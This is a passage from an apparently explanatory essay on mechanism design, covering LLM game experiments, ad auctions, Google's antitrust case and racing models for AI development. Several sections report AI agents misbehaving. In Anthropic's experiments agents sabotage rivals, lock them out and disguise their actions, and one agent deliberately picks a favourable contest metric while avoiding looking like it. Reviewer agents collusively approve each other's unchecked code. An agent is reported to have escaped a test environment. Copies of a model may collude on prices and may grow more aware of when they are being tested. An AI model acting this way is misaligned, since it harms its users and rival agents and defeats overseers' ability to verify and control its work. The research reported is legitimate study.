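The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Researchers told each model to maximize its own points and disguised the names of the actions so that it could not just recall a textbook answer. In the games with repetition or reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players could see what happened in the last three rounds.

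For mediators and contracts, each model proposed terms and the group voted on which proposal to use. The researchers supplied the framework and its enforcement. Every possible group of models played every game three times under each set of rules except reputation, where partners kept changing. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after better-scoring models spread through the population.

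| Added rules | Equal numbers of each model | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' own past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partners' own rounds only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without added rules, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. Contracts recovered about 80% of the possible gain with the same models and the same selfish instructions. The order of the top three is less certain, because results varied widely between games, especially under repetition.

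Self-interest was the most common reason the models gave for their choices. They also often referred to the other players' best strategies. Mechanism designers hope for this kind of reasoning, because cooperation that depends on generosity may disappear when a less generous agent arrives.

### When better-scoring models spread

The last column of the table comes from replicator dynamics, a calculation in which types that score above average become more common. At each of 1,000 steps, Tewolde and colleagues multiplied each type's share of the population by e raised to a tenth of its score, then rescaled the shares to add up to 100%.

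In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose the population starts with half always cooperating and half always defecting. If a share c cooperates, a cooperator earns 2c on average and a defector earns 3c + (1 − c), or 1 + 2c. Defectors always earn 1 more, so each step multiplies the ratio of cooperators to defectors by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. Cooperators fall to 27% of the population after 10 steps and below 1% after 50. The average payoff, 1 + c, falls from 1.5 to almost 1.

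With an added contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2, a cooperator always earns 2 and a defector always earns 1. Cooperators now have an advantage as large as the one defectors had without the contract. The share of cooperators rises to 73% after 10 steps and above 99% after 50, and the average payoff climbs towards 2. The same selection process that destroys cooperation without the contract spreads it when the contract is added.

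Something similar happened with the six models. Without added rules, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Its rivals exploited this, and it died out. With a mediator, GPT-4o scored 0.24 in the mixed population, compared with 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning, partly because it often failed to hand its decision to the mediator. As such models became rarer, almost all the remaining models cooperated.

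In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest score, when all models were equally common. Its score dropped as the population changed, and it finished second from last.

Alexander argues that competition eliminates whatever doesn't help competitors win. The argument holds in the games without added rules, where selection removed most of the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediators or contracts, cooperating helped a model win, so stronger competition improved the result. Repetition is especially informative because it needs no binding promises.

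But the calculation can only change how common each of the six models is. It reuses scores from games already played, so no model learns and no new competitor appears. In a real market, a developer could train a model specifically to exploit a badly written contract. Tewolde and colleagues leave for later research how well the rules would withstand such models.

### Good records and bad judgments

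Reputation can support full cooperation in theory, but it helped least in practice. The models were less willing to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. In the public goods and traveller's games, all the models except the two Geminis free-rode or undercut at least half of the time in the opening round, so many players had a bad record from the start.

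In theory, information about a partner's earlier partners should improve scores by helping players tell cheats from players who punish cheats, but the average score was 0.23 with this information and 0.32 without it. The difference is small compared with the variation between games. The models may have had trouble using long histories, since they also cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds.

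Contracts and mediators required less of most players, because a group needed only one good proposal and enough votes to adopt it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Fewer contracts met this standard in the trust game, where 83% of Claude's did, compared with only half to two thirds of the other models'.

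The models and their instructions stayed the same, so the added rules best explain the differences in the table. For these four games, the results refute the strong reading of "inevitable". They fit the default reading much better, since the models defected until someone added rules.

But the games had only two or three players with at most four actions each, and everyone knew exactly what each outcome was worth. A computer enforced every contract and made every move a mediator had promised. These conditions remove the hardest parts of a rule-maker's job, which are finding out what people want, noticing what they have done and enforcing agreements.

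### Millions of requests for 117 jobs

Anthropic has run more open-ended experiments, in which agents work with real software and can take almost any action a programmer could. In one, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second and quickly flooded the system. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

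An agent that asks more often is more likely to get the next free place but slows the system for everyone else, like a driver on Pigou's narrow road. A limit on requests would be a simple remedy, because the system can count them. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate. Anthropic does not report how the system performs with either remedy, or how many jobs it could have handled, so the experiment shows that the default can be very bad but not how easy it is to fix.

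Copies of the same model may make such problems worse because they tend to act alike. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their version of a program. When agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at once. Repetition may therefore not work as well everywhere as it did for Tewolde and colleagues.

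### Three agents with incompatible goals

Anthropic also tested three copies of a model on tasks that could not all be completed. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for up to four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals', sometimes locking rivals out of the system or disguising their own actions. At least two of the three tasks had to fail, but the fighting caused further losses and helped none of the people who had assigned the tasks.

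Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or nothing was settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models tested usually reached a settlement within two hours.

In many of the successful runs, the agents realized that their rivals had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologized, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. The researchers had added no new rule for Mythos 5, so its results suggest that changing the agents can sometimes have the same effect as changing the rules.

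The number of truces doesn't measure the damage done beforehand. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner. The researchers didn't test obvious rule changes, such as giving one agent control of the program or requiring a person's approval before anyone replaced it.

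In several runs, Mythos 5 agents made their own rule. They agreed to hold a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and that the winner would take over. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their tasks.

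The contest resolved the conflict efficiently, as a good mechanism should. But it chose the best program only if speed mattered most. The people who had asked for the other languages might have cared more about whether their staff could read and maintain the program, and nobody consulted them. A participant picked the metric, and the losers accepted it on behalf of users who did not know about the contest.

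### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Rule-makers often have to correct behaviour that has already taken hold. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's code. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete test log. The logs ran to thousands of characters, but the agents could exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages. No agent could meet the standard, so the agents were supposed to reject everything.

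The reward encouraged them to do otherwise. An agent earned 10 points for a verdict that matched the true quality of the work, and approving was usually the correct guess. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents approved. Pairs that received no rewards never colluded in ten rounds. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 rewarded pairs once they had colluded twice, then continued each pair's history under different conditions.

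| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

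The figures show the share of later rounds in which both agents approved. Most pairs kept approving even when breaking the rule no longer earned them a reward. Their memory of earlier rounds kept the habit going, and erasing only part of that memory usually did not stop it.

The unexplained penalty was a weak test of what penalties can do. If nine tenths of the work is sound, then on average approving earns 9 points without the penalty and loses 1 with it, while rejecting earns 1 either way. The agents therefore had only a small incentive to change, and only four rounds to discover it. The audit message described what they had done wrong, and it had a clear effect on GPT-6-Luna.

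Replacing one member of a pair also had mixed results. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never approved anything, but the old member went on approving between 56% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion often returned. For Gemini, it formed within five rounds in 13 of 15 pairs with one experienced member, compared with 4 of 15 pairs with two new members. Collusion returned even when the replacement was a different model, in 69 of 90 pairs.

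Repairing the rule worked best, and the agents improved at once without penalties or monitoring. After telling the agents that they could now send complete logs, Cahyono planted faulty code. DeepSeek and GPT-6-Luna agents with a history of collusion approved none of it, and Gemini agents approved 2 of 45 faulty pieces.

"Collusion" is a harsh word for what these agents did, because their instructions set a standard that nobody could meet, and accepting a summary was a sensible way to get work done. The danger was that they kept accepting summaries after the reason for doing so had gone. Cahyono used a single kind of task and studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds, a selection that may make the habit look more persistent than it is. Still, the experiment somewhat supports Manheim's warning about delay, because a change in incentives that might have prevented the behaviour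 did not reliably undo it. It also supports the view that failure can be a design fault, since the agents went back to checking each other's work as soon as the rules made that possible.

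## Advertising markets, where the rule-maker has interests of its own

Unlike researchers who test rules on learning agents, the companies that run online advertising auctions profit from the markets whose rules they write. They have redesigned those auctions several times since 1997, and programs have done some of the bidding for more than 20 years. The record therefore covers what bidders did before and after each redesign.

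### Why keyword bids moved in cycles

In the mid-1990s, websites mostly charged a negotiated fee for every thousand times an ad appeared. In 1997 GoTo, a search company that became Overture and later part of Yahoo, began to auction keywords, with advertisers bidding for clicks from people who searched for a particular word. The highest bidder's ad came first on the page, and each advertiser paid the amount it had bid for each click. Advertisers could change their bids at any time.

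*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) uses an example to explain why such an auction never settles. The top slot on a page gets 200 clicks an hour and the second slot gets 100. Advertisers A, B and C value a click at $10, $4 and $2.

C will not pay more than $2, so B can get the second slot by bidding $2.01, and A can get the top slot by bidding $2.02. But outbidding A by one cent would double B's clicks, so B bids $2.03. A then bids $2.04, and the price keeps rising.

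The climb stops at about $3. At $2.01, B earns $1.99 on each of the second slot's 100 clicks, or $199 an hour. The top slot would earn B $202 at $2.99 but only $198 at $3.01. So once A bids $3.00, B drops back to $2.01, A follows to $2.02, and the climb starts again.

The clicks are worth $2,400 an hour to the two advertisers when A is on top and $1,800 when B is. If A and B spend equal time there, the average is $2,100, so the cycle wastes an eighth of the possible value. These figures cover the advertisers and the search engine, since payments between them cancel out, but not the people searching.

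Real bids followed the same pattern. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, examined a year of bids from 2002 and 2003 in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets. They found gradual rises followed by sudden drops on most keywords, most of the time. Overture itself supplied software that made the cycles worse. It raised a bid by a cent whenever that would win a higher place, and lowered it whenever the advertiser could keep the same place for less.

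How quickly advertisers could change their bids also mattered. Suppose A has a program that reacts at once, while B and C can change their bids only once a day. B knows that A will immediately beat any bid B can afford, so B stays at $2.01. A then pays $2.02 a click, and would pay no more even if a click were worth $100 to it.

### Google's second-price rule

In February 2002 Google introduced the generalized second-price (GSP) auction for its own keywords. Each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below, plus a cent. An advertiser no longer has to keep trimming its bid, because that bid doesn't set the price it pays. Overture later adopted the rule too.

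If all three advertisers in the example bid honestly, A pays $4 a click and B pays $2, ignoring the extra cent. VCG would instead charge A for the harm it does to the others. Without A, B would move up and gain 100 clicks worth $4 each, and C would get 100 clicks worth $2 each. A would therefore pay $400 + $200 = $600 an hour.

| Rule | Value of clicks per hour | A pays | B pays | Search engine gets |
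|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, average over the cycle | $2,100 | about $375 | about $375 | about $750 |
| GSP, honest bids | $2,400 | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |
| VCG, honest bids | $2,400 | $600 | $200 | $800 |

GSP and VCG both recover the lost value and differ only in how they divide it. But bidding honestly is not always the best choice under GSP. Suppose the second slot gets 199 clicks an hour instead of 100. If A bids its true value of $10, it earns $6 on each of 200 clicks, or $1,200 an hour. If it bids $3, it falls to the second slot, pays $2 a click and earns $8 on each of 199 clicks, or $1,592 an hour.

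Some manipulation therefore continued after the repair. In March and April 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten search phrases about every seven minutes. On both Google and Yahoo, the top ad stayed in place for a median of 14 minutes before another replaced it. On Yahoo, two websites about mesothelioma, a cancer, kept taking the top place from each other within 7 to 21 minutes.

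However, the median exaggerates the instability. It was also 14 minutes for "arthritis" on Google, but one ad held the top place for 98% of the nearly two days in the published log. A rival interrupted it seven times, for a few minutes each time. Without bid data, Edelman and Ostrovsky could not confirm that advertisers were still cycling.

### Why Google did not switch to VCG

According to *GSP — The Cinderella of Mechanism Design* (Wilkens, Cavallo and Niazadeh, 2017), Google realized within months of launching GSP that it was not the proper general form of Vickrey's auction, but by then it was too entrenched to replace. Google's advertising material nonetheless credited the design to Nobel Prize-winning economics.

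Edelman and colleagues suggest several reasons for keeping GSP. VCG is hard to explain to advertisers, and a new system costs money to build and test. VCG also collects less than GSP from the same bids, so revenue would fall if advertisers were slow to raise their bids to their values.

Once advertisers adjust their bids, the search engine may earn no more under GSP than under VCG. Edelman and colleagues studied GSP equilibria in which no advertiser wants to trade places with the one above. In all of them, the search engine earns at least as much as under VCG. In the first example, the search engine earns least in the equilibrium of this kind where B bids $3 instead of $4, which lowers A's payment to the VCG level of $600.

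Edelman and Ostrovsky also estimated what VCG would have earned in place of Overture's first-price auctions. VCG revenue came to 66% of actual revenue on an average keyword and 107% on popular keywords, which had at least ten bidders on average. They took each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its value for a click. The real figures could be higher, since an advertiser may value a click more than it ever bids. The estimate doesn't clearly show which auction would have earned more. There is stronger evidence that the old auction lost value, because the advertiser who most wanted the top slot was often not in it.

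### Autobidders and the failure of the old theorems

Most advertisers now give an autobidder a budget or a target, such as $2 of sales for every dollar spent, instead of choosing a bid for each keyword. The software then buys as much as it can within those limits. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* cites a 2020 estimate that autobidders handled more than 80% of online advertising traffic.

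Economists call an advertiser of this kind a value maximizer. It wants the most value it can get within a cost limit, rather than the largest gap between value and price, which is what Vickrey's bidder wants. Wilkens and colleagues, two of whom worked at Yahoo, argue that advertisers behaved like this anyway. Brand managers have orders to reach as many people as possible within a budget. Other advertisers test a website with a small sum and spend more if the return is good enough.

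GSP suits such advertisers well within a single auction. If the two slots get 200 and 199 clicks, a value maximizer keeps the top slot for one more click, as long as it can afford the price. It therefore has no reason to understate what it is willing to pay. Wilkens and colleagues think this explains GSP's success.

Problems start when one target covers many auctions. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* gives an example with two bidders and two items. Suppose a shoe shop values an ad on a running website at $100 and an ad on a cycling website at nothing. A bicycle shop values the cycling ad at $99 and the running ad at nothing. Each shop uses an autobidder that maximizes the total value of the ads it wins without spending more than that total.

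Nobody else wants the running ad, so the shoe shop's program gets it for free. That leaves the program $100 to spend, all of which it bids on the cycling ad. The bicycle shop's program can't match this without paying more than $99 for an ad worth $99. Neither program can do better by changing only its own bids, so this is an equilibrium. The ads produce $100 of value when they could have produced $199.

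Under Wilkens and colleagues' definition, the shoe shop would not buy a worthless ad, because their value maximizer prefers to save money when value is equal. But the result hardly changes if the cycling ad is worth $1 to the shoe shop. Its program can then spend up to $101 in all, and it gains $1 of value by outbidding the bicycle shop's $99 by a cent. Total value is $101, about half of the best possible $199.

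A shop trying to maximize profit would never pay $99.01 for an ad worth $1. Vickrey's theorem assumes that bidders judge each purchase separately, but an autobidder can offset overpaying in one auction with a bargain in another. A second-price auction doesn't prevent this, because the shoe shop could bid $101 for the cycling ad and pay the bicycle shop's bid of $99.

### Why the loss stops at half

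First-price auctions among such autobidders lose at most half of the best possible value in any equilibrium. The proof starts by noting that each program could bid its full value for every ad without breaking its target. In equilibrium, the program must therefore receive at least as much value as those bids would bring.

Now take each ad and the bidder who values it most. If that bidder's full-value bid would win, the ad's value counts towards what the bidder already receives. If it would lose, somebody else is paying more than the ad is worth to anyone. Adding up all the ads gives

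total value received + total payments ≥ best possible value.

The targets keep total payments from exceeding total value. Bidders therefore receive at least half the best possible value. When some bidders are autobidders and others maximize profit, the guarantee for first-price auctions falls to about 46%.

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers*, prove that GSP can lose almost all of the achievable value in the worst case, while VCG keeps at least half if bidders avoid plainly inferior strategies. This worst case for GSP requires the second ad slot to get almost no clicks compared with the first, which they consider unlikely in practice. GSP's guarantee improves when clicks fall more gradually from slot to slot.

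Advertisers may also give their own bidding software false information. The survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) reports that in second-price auctions, an advertiser can gain by misstating its target or budget. First-price auctions remove this incentive, but only if the software must bid the same fraction of value for every ad.

### Price floors and other repairs

Minimum prices can prevent the shoe shop's detour. Suppose the platform predicts what each ad is worth and sets minimum prices of $90 for the running ad and $89 for the cycling ad. The shoe shop must pay at least $90 for the ad it wants, which leaves it $11 at most. The bicycle shop gets the cycling ad, and the ads produce the full $199.

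In *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025) calculated how the guarantee improves as the floors get better. If every floor is at least a fraction η of the most that any bidder could be made to pay, first-price auctions among autobidders keep at least 1/(2 − η) of the best possible value, which is 67% when η is 0.5 and 91% when it is 0.9. The result requires every ad to sell, so a platform that overestimates values and sets its floors too high loses the guarantee.

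Other recent designs guarantee revenue. *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (Liu, Shen and Wang, 2026) proposes that the platform compute prices at which advertisers' demand for ad space equals the supply. Advertisers do best by reporting their budgets and targets truthfully, and the platform earns at least half of the maximum revenue any feasible rule could collect. The design assumes the platform already knows what each ad is worth to each advertiser.

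Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms*, prove a similar guarantee for software that scales all of an advertiser's bids down to fit its budget. In one of their examples, the first buyer values some ad space at $10 and has $6 to spend, and the second values it at $4 and has $4 to spend. If the platform could charge them different prices, it would sell 60% of the space to the first for $6 and the rest to the second for $1.60, collecting $7.60. With a single price, it can collect only $6. No rule with a single price can guarantee more than half of what the platform would earn by charging different prices.

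Simulations suggest that some designs could do far better than GSP. *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026) simulated a new auction using bidding data from a large online retailer. In the simulation, publisher revenue rose by 91%, advertisers' welfare by 62% and total welfare by 79%. These results depend on estimates of what the ads were worth to advertisers, and the advertisers did not actually bid under the new rules.

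Live tests tend to compare smaller changes. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, ran a new autobidder on a third of its advertising traffic for 13 days while the existing one handled another third. *PlatformBid* (2026) reports that the new autobidder brought the platform 0.30% more revenue and scored 0.68% higher on a measure of conversions, such as sales. Kuaishou then adopted the software for its live-stream ads.

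Bidders' reactions are one reason to distrust forecasts of large gains. As *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) explains, even a more accurate prediction of who will click changes how autobidders bid, so its effect on revenue and welfare is hard to foresee. The experiments in *Certified Boost Design for Quality-Aware Auto-Bidding* (2025) measure what happens when bids drift after the platform has set its rules, but they exclude bidders who adapt to those rules.

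### The move to first-price display auctions

Search engines had abandoned first-price auctions, but the market for display ads, such as banners on news sites, switched to them. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (Lahaie, Schaeffer and Zhou, 2025) dates the first switches by well-known exchanges to 2017. Google's exchange switched in September 2019, and the whole industry had done so by the end of that year.

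Lahaie and colleagues, who work at Google, attribute the change partly to demands for transparency and partly to header bidding, in which a publisher collects offers from several exchanges at once. When exchanges compete, a second-price auction inside each one can make the highest bidder lose. Suppose one exchange has bids of $10 and $2 and sends the publisher a price of $2, while another has bids of $5 and $4 and sends $4. The publisher accepts $4, and the advertiser who bid $10 loses. If both exchanges send their highest bids instead, that advertiser wins.

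The repair created a new problem for bidders, who now had to guess how far below their values to bid. Software companies sold programs to make this guess, and exchanges began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won.

These reactions make the effect on revenue hard to measure. Suppose two advertisers value an ad at $10 and $6 and bid those amounts. The seller gets $6 in a second-price auction. On the day it switched to a first-price auction, it would get $10, but the price would fall back towards $6 as the first advertiser learned how little it needed to bid. Comparing revenue in the weeks before and after the switch would mostly measure how slowly bidders learned.

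Video advertising has since complicated the feedback that exchanges give bidders. Suppose three advertisers each bid $10 for space in a 30-second video break, one with a 30-second ad and two with 15-second ads. The two short ads win because their bids total $20. Either of the winning advertisers could have bid almost nothing and still won, as long as the other bid $10. If the exchange tells both of them this and both cut their bids to almost nothing, they lose to the long ad.

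For the same reason, VCG would charge the two winners nothing, although a rival was willing to pay $10 for the break. The most valuable ads would run, but the publisher would earn nothing. Lahaie and colleagues therefore tested other kinds of feedback that account for several bidders changing their bids together.

### When the auctioneer also competes

A company that runs an auction may also supply the bidding software and predict what the ads are worth. These roles give it more ways to repair the market and to favour itself. The 2024 survey describes a result in which a platform would earn less if it withdrew target-based autobidders. It also cites a model in which autobidding harms sales outside the platform and leaves consumers worse off, because the platform knows things about users that advertisers don't.

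The main legal test of such a conflict is *United States v. Google*, which the Justice Department and several states filed in 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court for eastern Virginia, ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in advertising technology. Macpherson (2026), the policy director of an advocacy group, argues in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too* that Google's dominance has also fuelled disinformation and raised the prices of goods. Those claims are separate from the ruling.

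The case centred on two Google products, DFP, which publishers use to choose which ads appear on their pages, and AdX, an exchange that auctions the space. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, reports that the court found Google had unlawfully tied the two. According to Montoya, a critic of the later remedies, the court also found that Google used dozens of policies to disadvantage competitors and tilt auctions in its favour.

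Three of these policies concerned the auction rules directly. "First Look" gave AdX a chance to buy an ad slot before other exchanges could compete. "Last Look" let AdX see the best competing price before it bid. "Unified Pricing Rules" prevented publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for other buyers.

A last look is valuable for the same reason that a fast bidding program was valuable on Overture. Suppose an advertiser on a rival exchange values an ad slot at $8 and bids $5, while an advertiser on AdX values it at $6. If AdX can see the $5 bid, its advertiser can win with $5.01. The slot then goes to the advertiser who values it less, and the $2 difference in value is lost. The losing advertiser might bid more next time, but it would have to do so without seeing AdX's offer.

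### Conduct rules instead of a breakup

On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused the government's request to make Google sell AdX and separate DFP from the rest of its advertising business. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she also declined to make Google publish the logic DFP uses to pick the winning ad. The order set a 30-day deadline for a final judgment.

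The court unsealed its full opinion later that month. As Montoya summarizes it, Brinkema thought that a breakup would be too complex, that no buyer had committed to AdX, and that rules on data sharing and compatibility could achieve the same result. She also considered that AI might threaten the growth of display advertising on the open web.

The new rules are meant to let other exchanges compete with AdX on equal terms. DFP must work with those exchanges the same way it works with AdX and give them the same real-time data. Publishers no longer have to use AdX to reach advertisers who buy through AdWords, Google's most popular buying tool. AdWords may not steer bids to Google's own products unless advertisers' instructions about their returns require it. DV360, the tool that large advertisers use, is exempt from the data-sharing and compatibility rules.

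The Department of Justice (2026) called this substantial relief, although Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* notes that the department may still appeal the refusal to order a breakup. The head of PubMatic, another advertising technology company, said the rules would open both sides of the market for the first time in about 15 years. Montoya also sees them as a good first step, but objects that they last six years instead of the 15 the government wanted and that the judge rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation.

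If a breakup forced Google to sell AdX, Google would no longer profit from steering auctions towards it. Under conduct rules it still profits, so a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee have to detect any favouritism. The government presented evidence that Google had replaced abandoned policies with new ones that served the same purpose, but Montoya says the judge gave this evidence little weight. If the government was right, a list of forbidden practices has the same weakness as a contract that cannot penalize a harmful action nobody thought to define. Publishing DFP's logic would have made some of those actions easier to spot.

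Better auction rules were available in both search and display advertising, which counts against the strong reading of "inevitable". But the auction owners' incentives to adopt them differed. Edelman and colleagues suggest that competition between search engines may have helped keyword auctions improve so quickly. Google had to win advertisers from Overture in 2002, and its more stable auction helped. In display advertising, the court found that Google was a monopolist, and some of the rules that hurt publishers and rival exchanges protected its position. Changing those rules took a lawsuit that lasted more than three years.

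## Who could set and enforce rules among advanced AI systems

A court, a monitor and a technical committee back Google's new advertising rules. Nobody has comparable authority over trade between AI agents, or over the race to build more capable models. Mechanism design assumes that somebody can enforce the rules, identify the participants and measure what they do. Defenders of the strong reading of "inevitable" can argue that these assumptions fail for advanced AI, both among the agents and among the companies that develop them.

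### Markets for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to form their own economic layer. On the current path, they expect that nobody will plan this economy and that it will be permeable, meaning that trouble inside it can easily spread to the human economy. No single company can prevent this, because permeability depends on what all the companies do.

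In one of their examples, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for a payment from the other in a currency made for agents, which it can later spend on something its user cares about more. A separate currency would also partly protect people's savings from a crash among agents, although the currency would have to be exchangeable for ordinary money to be of much use.

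For shared resources such as computing time, Tomašev and colleagues suggest an auction based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of the agents' currency and faces the same prices, so anyone who prefers another user's purchases could have bought them instead. This removes the advantage that VCG gives to rich participants. But a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly or get more out of the same computing time, and people without agents have no say in the result.

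The auction also needs strict rules on identity. If ten users get 100 credits each, each has a tenth of the total. If one of them registers three agents as three people, that user has 300 of 1,200 credits, or a quarter. Tomašev and colleagues mention credentials, registration and monitoring as likely requirements.

Some of the technical groundwork exists. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to software tools, and Agent2Agent lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, adds signed mandates that record what a user has allowed an agent to buy. These standards make it easier to identify agents and check their authority, but they don't give agents a reason to cooperate. Google also sells agents, so it has a stake in the rules, as it did in advertising.

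### Loopholes and copies

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A designer can forbid known tricks, but Manheim expects more sophisticated agents to cause more kinds of failure.

The designer can instead forbid everything that is not on a list. If a mandate allows an agent to spend up to $200 on a flight, the bank's software can refuse a $300 payment without anyone having to anticipate how the agent might justify it. But the list also rules out useful actions nobody thought of, and permitted actions can still do harm in combination, as the phantom bookings did in Trivedi and colleagues' restaurant scenario. Greater capability therefore makes such rules harder to keep. It may also make good rules easier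 to write, since the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested differed widely in how often their contracts made cooperation worthwhile.

Registering the owner of each agent would stop one person from collecting three budgets, but it may not stop copies of the same model from coordinating. Two rival shops may both use the same model to set prices, and the copies may reach the same high price by the same reasoning, without exchanging a message that a regulator could find. Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to be better at coordinating and possibly better at colluding at the expense of outsiders.

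### Speed and hidden goals

Agents can make thousands of decisions before a person has read one of them. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that designers must therefore have safeguards in place beforehand, and cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have made American share prices collapse within minutes. An automatic rule in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software helped end the crash by halting trading in a key futures contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

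Speed is therefore less of an obstacle to rules that a program can apply, such as a spending limit or a trading halt, than to rules that take judgment to enforce, such as deciding whether a seller's agent misled a buyer's. People could review a sample of deals afterwards and set penalties large enough to make up for the violations they miss. Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in speed, because agents could negotiate compromises that their users would never have time to discuss. They warn that users with better agents would probably get better deals.

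A mechanism can work even when participants' goals are hidden. Vickrey designed his auction for bidders whose values nobody else could see. But a mechanism works by offering participants something they want or threatening them with something they want to avoid. A fine influences an agent that values money, and it influences other agents if their owners want to avoid paying and can retrain them. It has no effect on an agent whose goal money doesn't serve if the owner hasn't noticed that goal.

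Owners may find such goals harder to detect as models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the main methods of auditing models to become less effective and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them (quoted in Manheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, 2026).

Software might also make agreement easier. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's code. For example, a program could cooperate if the other's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting a different one. But today's AI models consist mostly of billions of learned numbers, and reading those numbers doesn't reveal how a model will behave in a new situation. Tennenholtz's result would become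 much more useful if researchers learned to verify a model's intentions by examining its internals.

### A race in which safety slows the winner

Rules for agents depend partly on the companies that train them, which also compete with each other. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. The winner's project then ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

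Suppose that capabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that each team regards a rival's victory as being as bad as a disaster. If n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each has a 1/n chance of winning when all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by about d. This gains it s · d in safe victories, but it loses d/n because the victories it would have had anyway are now less safe. The gain and the loss balance when

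s = 1/n.

If everyone's capability is public, the runner-up loses nothing by dropping its safety to zero, so it does. To stay ahead, the leader must then keep its safety no higher than its lead, which averages 1/(n + 1) in a race of n teams.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if capabilities are unknown | Chance of disaster if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
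| 10 | 90% | 91% |

In this model, adding teams or letting them know their rivals' progress raises the risk of disaster, while reducing hostility between them lowers it a great deal. If each of two teams values the other's safe victory half as much as its own, they choose full safety when they don't know their capabilities, but can still face a 42% chance of disaster when capabilities are public.

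One cautious team does not reduce the risk much alone. If two hostile teams without information both choose a safety level of 0.5 and one raises its level to 0.7, that team wins 32% of the time instead of 50%, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%.

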